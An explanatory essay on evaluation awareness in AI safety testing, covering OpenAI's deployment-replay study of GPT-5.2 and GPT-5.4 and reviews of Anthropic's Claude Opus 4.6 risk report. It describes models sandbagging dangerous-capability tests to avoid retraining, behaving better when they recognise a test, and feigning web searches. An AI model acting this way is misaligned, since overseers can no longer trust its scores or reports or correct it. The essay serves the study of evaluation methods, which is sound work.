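Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort scores in either direction. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid restrictions or retraining. It might also act more honestly or cooperatively on a test of how it tends to behave than it would in use.

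Suppose a model recognizes a share a of test runs, and its failure rate is u when it doesn't recognize the test and v when it does. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × u + a × v

Two versions of a model might each fail 10% of the runs they don't recognize as tests and 2% of the runs they do. If the old version recognizes 20% of the runs and the new one 60%, the measured failure rate falls from 8.4% to 5.2%. The new version looks safer, although both would fail 10% of the time if they never suspected a test. More trials would not remove this error, because it is systematic. The test can also understate a real improvement when both versions recognize the same share of runs. If that share is 60% and the failure rate in recognized runs stays at 2%, a fall from 10% to 5% in unrecognized runs lowers the measured rate by only 2 points.

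To correct for awareness, an evaluator would have to know how often it occurs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, measured it for GPT-5.2 in several ways:

| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Mentions a safety test in its reasoning | Reasons about how it is being checked |
|---|---|---|---|
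| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

For the first measure, a separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and judged whether it was a test. This shows whether the model can recognize a test, but not whether it did so while answering. The other measures count only what the model wrote in its reasoning, so they miss any recognition it didn't write down. For the scheming tests, the share of runs in which the model recognized the test while answering could therefore be anywhere from about 27% to nearly 100%.

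That range is too wide for a useful correction. Suppose a model fails in 1% of test runs and never fails when it recognizes the test. If it recognizes 27% of them, its failure rate in the rest is about 1.4%. If it recognizes 90%, the rate is 10%. If it recognizes all of them, the test provides no evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real.

Comparing the runs that mention a test with those that don't is also unreliable. Models may most easily recognize the most artificial scenarios, which may also be the most tempting, so the two groups can differ for reasons unrelated to awareness. The copy of GPT-5.2 that classified the conversations relied largely on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". An evaluator could learn more by randomly including or removing such signs in an otherwise identical scenario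 and measuring the effect on both awareness and behavior. A change in behavior would make the original score suspect, but the model might still have recognized the test in some other way even if its behavior stayed the same.

### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can also make the test more like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older version, cut them off after a user's message and had the new version write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of these replays as tests, about the same as for real conversations. AI graders counted misbehavior in the replies to predict how often it would occur in ordinary use. After each release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the actual ones.

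Across several GPT-5 releases, the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's standard set of challenging prompts predicted it correctly in 7, about as often as guessing would. The sample is small, and McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.06 even with the most favorable overlap between the two sets of results.

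The challenging prompts may have performed poorly partly because OpenAI selects them from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so they concentrate on those models' weaknesses. A new version with just as many weaknesses in different places would do better on these prompts without being safer overall, which is another form of regression to the mean.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 types of misbehavior before looking at the outcomes. Where both methods gave an estimate, the replays predicted rates somewhat better than the challenging prompts did (p = 0.047). But the replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous version. They had a clearer advantage for the rates that changed most, with smaller errors in 8 of 11 cases.

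The largest error was for cases where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A safety score can therefore be far off even if the test uses real conversations, so an evaluator comparing two versions should replay both with the same software.

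Misbehavior in real use also varied over time within a single release. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one release to the next, although some categories changed much more between releases. OpenAI updated its instructions to the models during the same period, which may explain part of the variation. Comparing the old version's rate in one month with the new version's rate in another can confuse a change in the model with a change in its users or instructions. Replaying the same conversations with both versions avoids this problem.

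Agent runs are harder to replay because the agent's actions depend on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool responses. When that model had access to the original code, past tool responses and other aids, a model trying to tell real runs from simulated ones did no better than chance.

Outsiders can apply the method to public conversations. Using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the researchers correctly predicted in 63.9% of comparisons which of two models would misbehave more. This is better than guessing but too unreliable for a decision about one release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents replays as an addition to targeted tests. Ordinary conversations rarely contain the extreme situations where a failure would do the most harm,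 so evaluators still have to construct those situations, which may again look like tests.

### System cards and outside reviews

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its test results. To compare safety scores from two cards, a reader needs to know the number of trials and whether both versions faced the same scenarios, judge and software. The reader also needs to know which checkpoint of each model the evaluators tested. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint and another one two days later. Either may have behaved differently from the released model.

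Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results gave little evidence about its alignment. A count of serious failures would be zero, the same as for a model that had passed a convincing test. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, partly because the model might have recognized the tests.

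Companies' overall risk ratings are even harder to compare than test scores, because they are judgments and have no standard error. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in its previous report to "low". Ratings can also change because a company learns something about the past. According to the same post, Anthropic retroactively revised another rating after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters.

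Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its misalignment rating with many claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the alignment assessment makes severe unknown misalignment unlikely, and that experience with earlier models supports the same conclusion. The last claim applies evidence from earlier versions to newer ones, but the report also warns that behavior could change suddenly as models grow. Another limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

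Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

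Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited ability is the main reason for the low rating, a more capable version could be riskier even with the same safety scores.

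Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. She adds that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. To judge whether a better score reflects a change in behavior outside the test, outsiders would need to know how closely the new version's training resembled the test.
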